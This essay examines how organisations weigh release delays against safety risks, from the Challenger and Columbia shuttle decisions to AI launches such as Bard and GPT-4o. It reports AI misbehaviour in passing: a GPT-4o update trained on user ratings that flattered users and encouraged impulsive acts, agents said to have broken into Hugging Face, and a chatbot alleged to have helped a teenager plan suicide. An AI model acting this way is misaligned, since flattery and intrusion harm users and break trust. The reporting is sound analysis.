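On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rings and let hot gas escape. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, and the forecast was far colder than that.

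NASA managers on the conference call objected, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately, and one of them then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch over their engineers' objections. A joint failed, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

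Before a launch, engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, that this time they had to prove it was unsafe. Lund testified that they had looked for a way to prove this and failed. The commission concluded in its 1986 report that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also described the pressure on NASA, which had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990.

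The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. A drug company has to show that its drug works, so reviewers reject the drug if the data are poor. The Thiokol engineers had to show that the launch was dangerous, and it went ahead because their data were poor. An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides what to do if safety tests are inconclusive. If it holds a model back only when testers can demonstrate a danger, inconclusive tests will lead to release.

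The engineers had better evidence than they presented. According to the commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide cold from warm after seeing the results. The discussion that night centred on flights with damage, and temperature looked unimportant because one of them had launched at 75°F. Nobody compared the damaged flights with all the undamaged ones, nearly all of which had launched in warm weather.

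The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later estimated from pre-launch data that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. Waiting for warmer weather, probably only a few days in Florida, would therefore have lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points. NASA later paid roughly $1.7 billion for a replacement shuttle, so waiting would have reduced expected hardware losses alone by about $190 million, far more than a few days' delay would have cost.

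NASA bore much of this harm itself. It lost a shuttle and seven crew members on live television, and it did not launch another shuttle for 32 months. The first explanation for early release, that the harm falls on others, therefore fits poorly here. The managers might have worried more about explaining another delay than about a disaster, or they might have given too little weight to a small risk. They might also have believed that the risk was much lower than it was.

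The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues mainly for this last explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule, but concluded that they hadn't. Engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The process resembles the near-miss experiments, but it took years and involved careful technical work.

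Vaughan also reads the conference call differently from Boisjoly. NASA managers routinely questioned contractors hard and expected numbers to back up a recommendation, and Thiokol was contradicting its own earlier assurances that the boosters could fly. The managers could therefore believe they were being rigorous. They had also shown they were willing to wait by postponing this launch several times, most recently that same day. In her account, pressure to keep flying mattered mainly because it had long before shaped what people at NASA regarded as normal.

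The disagreement affects what an AI company should do. If managers knowingly trade safety for speed, changing their pay or making them liable could stop them. If they sincerely misjudge the risk, those measures will do less, because someone who expects no disaster doesn't expect to be punished for one. In the earlier formula for the best release date, Vaughan's managers have the wrong p0, the chance of disaster, but may give harm a normal weight. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, since pressure to launch may make it easier to believe that launching is safe.

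Both accounts concern a launch that people have studied because it failed. NASA postponed many other launches, and nobody can say which of those delays saved a crew. The case shows how a careful organisation can approve a dangerous launch, but not how often this happens.

### Columbia and the space station deadline

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that a deadline had influenced how managers dealt with the foam.

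NASA had committed to launching Node 2, a part of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The launch would complete the core of the American section and show Congress and the White House that the agency could keep to a plan. Managers received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the schedule left little room for delay, and that pressure to meet it had encouraged managers to accept faults because earlier flights had survived them.

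In October 2002, foam broke off during a shuttle launch and dented one of the boosters. Managers could have classed this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required a formal resolution. They gave it a lower classification instead, and NASA launched two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, before finishing the analysis. When foam struck Columbia's wing, engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, and that managers worried about the foam mainly because repairs might delay later flights.

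The date gave managers a reason not to call the foam a danger, because doing so would have delayed other launches, but it didn't force anyone to ignore a known hole in the wing. Release rules at AI companies can create the same temptation. Under OpenAI's framework, the people who interpret a model's test results can affect its launch date by deciding whether it has crossed a danger threshold.

The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to decide such questions, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It drew heavily on Vaughan's work and heard evidence from her. In its report, the board applied both explanations for Challenger to Columbia: years of harmless foam strikes had made the problem look routine, and the deadline gave managers little reason to reexamine it.

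A launch date can create the same kind of pressure at an AI company as the Node 2 deadline did at NASA, and a competitor can add to it. But a company can restrict or withdraw a model it hosts, whereas NASA can't undo a shuttle launch. Even so, the Columbia board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early in the flight.

After both shuttle disasters, investigators had wreckage, film and a known time of failure, and within months they traced each disaster to a particular part and the decisions behind it. NASA then grounded its shuttles for more than two years and redesigned the parts that had failed. If an AI office assistant adds to fraud that was already common, investigators may have no such event to examine.

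## What delay and harm have cost AI companies so far

In the office-assistant example, the sales team put the cost of a six-week hold at $120 million, and the company paid a tenth of any damage from fraud. Both numbers were hypothetical, but financial and legal records now allow a rough check of them. This is mainly because Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, which describes its business and risks to investors before it sells them shares. Anthropic raised $81 billion, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

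### How quickly a new model loses its lead

Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the company with the most capable model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company that delays a release by six weeks could lose most of a typical lead if its rival's launch date doesn't change.

A model keeps earning money for only a short time after it loses the lead. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Delaying a closed model by six weeks would use up about a third of that gap if the open models arrived on the same date regardless. If their developers learn from the closed model's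 answers, the delay would hold them back too, and the company would lose less.

Prices also fall while a company waits. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance has dropped from $17 to 50 cents since the end of 2024. At a steady rate, that is a drop of about a fifth every six weeks. But a company whose model can do something no other model can may be able to keep its price up until a rival catches up.

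A short commercial life is a bigger problem for a model that hasn't recovered its development costs. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that OpenAI earned less gross profit during GPT-5's roughly four months as its main model than it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. Much of that research also helped OpenAI build later models, so GPT-5 could still have been worth building. But the estimate may help explain why a company would be reluctant to lose six weeks of a four-month run to a delay.

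### What six weeks are worth

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A six-week delay would cost it $7.7 billion in revenue only if all sales stopped, but customers keep using the models they already have. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, points out that Anthropic released one model in September and two more in November, around the time it was postponing training the next one.

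Lost growth is a more realistic measure of what a hold costs. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, or about 3% a week. If a hold stopped that growth for six weeks without driving any customers away, Anthropic would miss about $0.8 billion in revenue during the hold. It would then earn about $250 million a week less than it would have without the hold, until it caught up.

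The two estimates for the hold differ by a factor of nearly ten, and the guess about fraud in the office-assistant example could be wrong by the same factor. A company can narrow the range for a particular launch because it knows its customers and order book, but it still has to guess what rivals will do during the hold.

A company also cannot check the estimate afterwards. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the public, from February to June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. It might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but the company's accounts cannot show by how much.

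In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't. In the passage he quotes, Amodei gives no amounts.

The losses from falling behind rivals are easier to see. In mid-August, shareholders were talking of a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic. After its quarterly growth slowed from about 145% to under 50%, expectations cooled to around $1.3 trillion, Hürriyet Daily News reports. The slowdown was modest in dollars, with revenue rising by $5.4 billion in the third quarter after rising by $6.9 billion in the second. In an earlier post on the prospectus, thezvi blames the slower growth partly on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with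 those of its rivals. A safety hold doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown. But someone deciding whether to delay a release, having seen investors react this way, would have reason to fear letting a rival have the best model for even a few weeks.

### Computing costs that continue during a delay

Anthropic rents most of its computing power under long contracts. Financial Express reports that by the end of September the company had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

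Anthropic owes many of these payments whether or not it uses the computers. One set of contracts, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, six weeks of payments come to about $4.3 billion.

Anthropic owes that $4.3 billion whether it releases a model on time or six weeks late, so the money isn't part of the cost of a hold. But because Anthropic can't return computers it has already agreed to rent, each dollar of sales it misses during a hold lowers its profit by nearly a dollar.

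However, Anthropic could use the computers set aside for a postponed training run to serve customers or test safeguards, which would offset part of the cost of the delay. The company is short of computing power. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

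Anthropic also has enough cash to meet its contracts without hurrying a release. At the end of June, before raising any money on the stock market, it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, thezvi notes. A company with similar bills and less cash might not survive a long delay.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves, since investors who were warned of a possible harm have a weaker case if they later sue. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, while SpaceX's devotes 38 of more than 250.

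Anthropic warns that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions, and that they could affect revenue growth, according to Hürriyet Daily News. As an example, the company says it had recently postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

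Investors thus learned of a safety delay as a financial risk. But the prospectus also warns them that training runs can fail, losing weeks or months of work and many millions of dollars, so a six-week postponement is not far outside the ordinary uncertainty of the business.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes harm to the public mostly through its effects on the company. If its models develop too quickly for it to put safeguards in place, it could face safety incidents, government intervention or damage to its reputation, any of which could hurt the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic ignores other people's losses.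 But the filing gives a dollar figure for the company's computing contracts and none for the damage its models might do.

Anthropic warns that a serious accident at any leading AI company could turn the public against the whole industry and bring strict new rules, Boston 25 News reports. By the same reasoning, rivals would bear some of the losses from an accident at Anthropic. Anthropic has no financial reason to take those losses into account, and might even gain if customers moved to it from a damaged rival.

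Anthropic's legal structure gives those who can delay a release some protection from impatient shareholders. The company explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so investors who disliked a delay could sell their shares but couldn't outvote them. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors.

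### Harm that victims can take to court

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, the largest known payment by an AI company for harm to outsiders. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, far more than the price of a copy. If the only loss was one missed sale per book, Anthropic's borne share (its payment divided by the harm) was well above one.

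This happened because American copyright law sets minimum damages for each work and the lawyers could compile a list of the books. The company had also made the copies itself, so nobody had to prove which company was responsible. Fraud victims have none of these advantages. The copyright case concerned how Anthropic obtained its training data, not a decision to release a model. Still, it shows that harm spread over hundreds of thousands of people can be expensive for a company when the victims can be counted.

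Some people have also attributed their losses to a particular product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August for wrongful death, negligence and defective design. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he was using. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that he misused the product. More families sued OpenAI in November 2025.

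In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits, including one brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died. The companies didn't disclose the terms. Confidential settlements can compensate families, but they also keep other companies from learning how much such a harm can cost them.

The conversations in these cases survived, so lawyers can read what the chatbot wrote and when, whereas a doctor couldn't tell whether Vioxx had caused a particular heart attack. The lawyers still have to prove that the conversation contributed to the death, which is difficult because people in distress may be at risk for many reasons. Even so, the evidence is much better than a fraud victim usually has.

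The penalties that governments can impose look small beside the revenue of a leading company:

| Amount | Size | Equivalent in Anthropic's third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with authors and publishers | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| Maximum European Union fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose AI models, 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, applied to Anthropic's first nine months of 2026 | About $1 billion | 5 days |
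| Maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models | $1 million | 8 minutes |

Regulators have rarely imposed fines close to these sums. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over its use of personal data, and OpenAI appealed. Investigations can burden a company before they lead to any fine, because they take up lawyers' and executives' time and may expose internal messages. The US Federal Trade Commission and the Senate began inquiries into AI companies in 2026. An inquiry makes the risk of a harmful release more concrete to a gatekeeper, though the victims receive nothing from it.

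Rapid growth makes a legal judgment easier to pay if it comes later. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, according to the German investors' article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). A $100 million judgment would have equaled 7% of the company's revenue in the earlier quarter but 0.6% in the later one. If harm takes years to reach a court, a company that expects to grow this fast has little reason to worry about a judgment, even if it expects to pay in full. A company whose sales had collapsed by the time of the judgment would find it harder to pay.

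### Insurance

Insurance could turn an uncertain future harm into a cost that the person who approves a launch sees beforehand. If an insurer raised the premium by $20 million because the office assistant wrote persuasive scam messages, the increase would appear in the same budget as the sales lost to a delay. The company would have a reason to build safeguards even if no fraud followed.

Insurers can do this only if they are willing to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, began offering them optional clauses that exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies. A company may be able to buy separate cover. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors about a catastrophe for which "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might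 have enough capacity or expertise.

A company without insurance may be more careful than an insured one because it has to pay for its own mistakes. But this incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's value. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of November, so if it caused $10 trillion in damage, it could pay for at most about 14%, even if a court took everything. Other people would therefore bear most of the extreme harm that Carlsmith worries about, whatever the law required.

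### Losses that nobody adds up

People outside the companies have borne other losses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform's staff had to investigate and repair the damage. Fraud victims lose savings, or their banks lose money refunding them. Companies report revenue every quarter, but no comparable figure exists for these losses. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024, but victims can seldom say whether the criminal used AI, and even less often which company's AI it was.

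Experts can disagree about the danger even after somebody has found a specific flaw. The US government flagged Anthropic's models as dangerous in June 2026. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rivals' models could find the same ones without anyone bypassing their safeguards, Fortune (2026) reports. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that largely agreed. If they were right, the expected harm was small and a delay would have achieved little, but the harm might have been large if the government was right. A gatekeeper would have had to choose between two informed opinions that differed far more than sales forecasts usually do.

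### What share prices reveal

Share prices seem to avoid these difficulties, because investors must value a delay or a scandal as soon as they hear of it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value that day.

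It would be easy to conclude that investors reward caution. But several other things happened at the same time.

- The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains.
- Investors had heard reports of a coming Anthropic announcement about encryption, and speculation that its November sales had beaten expectations, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*.
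- The shares were already recovering from a slump. They had risen 24% from their low on the previous Wednesday to Friday's close, before the announcement.
- The delay was partly old news, since Anthropic had told investors about a postponement of more than a month in October.

Forced buying by index funds doesn't guarantee a rise in share price either. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq 100 in July. Nobody can say how much of Anthropic's gain came from each cause.

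Tech Trenches acknowledges the forced buying but concludes that the market did not treat six weeks as a cost, which the share price can't show. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and did no other damage, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year, the company would lose about 1% of its value, or $13 billion. That loss would be impossible to detect in a share that moved by 16% in a day. Investors may also have welcomed Amodei's proposal, made in the same essay, for a law that would slow down rivals too.

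Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The share price did not fall sharply, which is consistent with his view but counts against the claim that investors always punish a company for announcing a safety delay.

Investors have sometimes reacted quickly to embarrassing releases. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than 7% on 8 February 2023, a loss of about $100 billion in market value, after an advertisement for the chatbot Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope. In February 2024, Alphabet's shares fell about 4% in a day after its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people and Google suspended that feature.

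The telescope error harmed hardly anyone. Investors seem to have read it as a sign that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just presented its own AI search engine. They punished a hurried release, but probably because they feared Google was late. A gatekeeper could conclude from this either that hurrying is risky or that delay is. A wave of fraud that nobody traced to Google would have harmed the public far more without affecting the company's share price.

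Share prices are even less informative about the worst outcomes. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who thinks this could happen has no reason to pay less for Anthropic than for any other investment, because all of them would then be worthless. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares during its scandals of 2026, so there was no daily price to show how investors reacted.

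### Which costs a gatekeeper can see

The argument for a tilt toward release depended on the cost of holding a model being probable, near, countable and easy to trace. These records support only part of that. Everyone inside a company can see that a launch is late and who delayed it, but outsiders often can't. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed training run. Even the company finds the loss hard to count, because it can't observe how many more customers an earlier release would have brought.

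The assumption about harm also fits some harms better than others. Copyright owners and bereaved families can identify a defendant, and their claims have already cost companies money or damaged their reputations. A gatekeeper may see the possible loss from these harms as clearly as she sees the delay. The assumption is much more accurate for untraceable fraud and for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

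A company also has no single borne share. The share was far above 100% for pirated books if the loss is measured as the price of a copy, it is probably close to zero for fraud that nobody can trace, and it can't exceed 14% for the $10 trillion disaster. A gatekeeper who looks only at past payments would spend most of her effort on harms that lawyers can already prove.

The remaining difference between the two costs may come more from who estimates them than from how certain they are. A company employs people to forecast sales, and they will estimate the cost of a six-week delay even if they could be wrong by a factor of ten. If nobody's job is to estimate the cost of the fraud, the gatekeeper has a figure only for the delay.

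## Reports of AI launches that went ahead despite objections

Google had a capable chatbot for about three years before it offered one to the general public. For most of that time, its leaders could easily imagine how a bad release would damage the company's reputation but could hardly see what they were losing by waiting. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than four months later, Google released its own chatbot, Bard, over objections from employees responsible for reviewing its AI products.

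### Google before and after ChatGPT

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started a chatbot as a side project, and the company described it in a 2020 research paper under the name Meena. His team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form. Google's leaders refused because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a former product manager quoted in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023. De Freitas and a colleague, Noam Shazeer, later asked for a public demonstration of an improved version called LaMDA, and executives refused. The two men left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which bereaved parents later sued.

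Google was cautious at least partly to protect itself. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared for the company's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. The executives knew a release could go badly, as Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler. Even after ChatGPT appeared, Entrepreneur reported, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk".

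ChatGPT's success gave Google a visible loss to weigh against that fear. In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten reviews for potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Meta employees also circulated memos asking for faster approvals.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, drew on 18 current and former employees and on internal documents. It reports that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her team that it might have to compromise to release products faster. Google scores each product's readiness in several categories. Gennai said products still had to score 100% in areas such as child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness.

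Employees who tested Bard reported that its instructions for landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its advice on scuba diving could kill. In February, one of them asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter.

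Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who chose a limited, experimental launch with disclaimers and stronger safeguards. If so, the people who approved Bard had seen the objections, which may have helped narrow the release. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The investigation describes dangerous answers in tests but no injuries to users.

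This is the clearest reversal in the public record, because Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, the technology that Google had been holding back. Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, but those improvements can't explain the sudden hurry in December. ChatGPT gave Google more to lose by waiting, and it also made a flawed chatbot less embarrassing to release, because millions of people had used one that made mistakes and still liked it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the earlier version had not reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that when ChatGPT came out, he "knew the window had shifted". According to employees, Google's leaders also expected the public to forgive faults in anything they called an experiment.

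Both changes affected what Google stood to lose. Neither made bad diving advice any less dangerous to divers.

At an antitrust trial in 2023, the US Department of Justice argued that Google had held its chatbots back to protect its search monopoly, and that its quick response to Microsoft proved it could have released them sooner. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that Google's head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, testified that releasing the technology was "not quite yet responsible" because of concerns about false and toxic answers. Each side had a legal reason to prefer its own explanation. The judge ruled against Google in 2024 over its payments to be the default search engine, so the ruling doesn't settle why it waited. Both explanations could be true, since a chatbot that answered questions directly might have embarrassed Google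 and also drawn people away from its search advertisements. In either case, Google changed its decision when a rival succeeded.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin now regards the company's delay in releasing a chatbot as a mistake. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Brin (2025) said the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". In that answer he mentioned the lead Google lost but not any harm the delay might have prevented. Such harm would be hard to count because it never happened, which is also why a gatekeeper gets little credit for preventing a disaster.

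### "Things that can be fixed later"

In 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in internal documents that the technology behind its chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of modern society. Microsoft still released the chatbot, six weeks before Google released its own. The April 2023 New York Times article that revealed the warnings drew on internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former employees of the two companies. Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* quotes the article at length.

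The newspaper had also seen an email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, who wrote that worrying at such a time about "things that can be fixed later" would be an "absolutely fatal error". He argued that the first company to introduce a product in a new field wins in the long term just because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". The companies told the newspaper that they had limited the first release of their chatbots and built filters against hate speech and other obvious harms.

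Schillace sent the email in March 2023, after Microsoft had already added the chatbot to its Bing search engine, so the email can't have caused that launch. It shows that one executive, when weighing delay against harm, treated a lost lead as permanent and a fault as temporary.

Some faults can be fixed after launch. When Bing's chatbot gave disturbing replies in long conversations, Microsoft limited the length of conversations within the month. But a company can't fix disinformation that people have already read and believed, and this was the harm Microsoft's employees had warned about. Schillace was also wrong to treat it as a rule that early leads last. Bing's share of the search market rose by less than one percentage point in 2023, although Microsoft had moved first. Google moved later, and its parent company was worth about $4 trillion by the end of 2025. Some leads do last, however,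 and ChatGPT kept many of the users it gained by being early.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The model was the company's first big chance to apply an early version of its Preparedness Framework. In a July 2024 Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet a launch date set by company leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week.

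One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke to the newspaper anonymously, agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said one week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

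The fallback makes the party look less reckless, since OpenAI could have launched something on that date whatever the tests found. It also reduced the pressure on the testers, because reporting a fault is easier when the company has a safe alternative ready than when the report would stop the whole launch. But the plan could help only if a week was long enough for the testers to find a fault and for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to study the results. The preparedness team had warned the group that it would have little time.

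Many of the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. OpenAI later rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which the company's rules allowed release. The company said it "didn't cut corners", that it had held back some audio and video features for further safety work, and that it would allow more time in future.

Families later sued OpenAI over what GPT-4o wrote to people in distress. The tests that OpenAI had squeezed into one week were for catastrophic dangers, so a second week of them would probably not have prevented that kind of harm.

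### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers less time to assess new models. Staff and outside groups had recently had only days, according to eight people familiar with the work cited in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) on Investing.com. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* attributes the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and quotes a current tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

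OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This could justify a shorter wait, because under the earlier formula for the best release date, a company that finds faults quickly may stop testing sooner. GPT-4 was also more of an unknown than an update to a familiar kind of model, so six months is not necessarily the right standard for every release.

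Automation doesn't help with faults that take people a long time to discover, though. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. A few days later OpenAI released o3, and METR, an independent organisation, said publicly that it had tested the model in a relatively short time. METR's statement carries more weight than another anonymous complaint would, because METR made it under its own name despite depending on AI companies for early access to their models.

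Neither the testers nor OpenAI published how many serious faults each extra week of testing had uncovered, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a short test was efficient or careless.

### The update that users liked

The best-documented case is a small release, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

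The fault arose in training. OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful separately, together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check.

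Before the launch, the people who decided had three kinds of evidence.

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update.
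- Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before its release said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".

OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was overruling the testers' vibe checks on the basis of test scores.

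The favourable A/B test result was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then measured whether users approved of it. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well because of the flattery, so the test could not have revealed the fault.

The objection was vague, however, and a company that stopped every release that made a tester uneasy would release very little. Whether to delay a release depends on how often the unease is justified. Suppose hypothetically that five updates in every 100 have a serious fault that the other tests miss, and that testers feel uneasy about four of those five and 19 of the 95 sound ones. The company would hold 23 updates to stop four bad ones, or about six delays for each bad release prevented. This is worthwhile if a bad release does more than about six times as much damage as a delay, provided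 the extra time is enough to find the fault.

A delay would have done little harm. ChatGPT users already had an earlier version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the changes to be subtle. In its account, OpenAI mentions no rival, deadline or lost sales, so the decision doesn't fit the economic models in which companies hurry because they fear each other. It looks more like Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a homeowner and a builder, in which attention goes to whatever can be measured, except that nobody at OpenAI needed a bonus to favour what could be measured.

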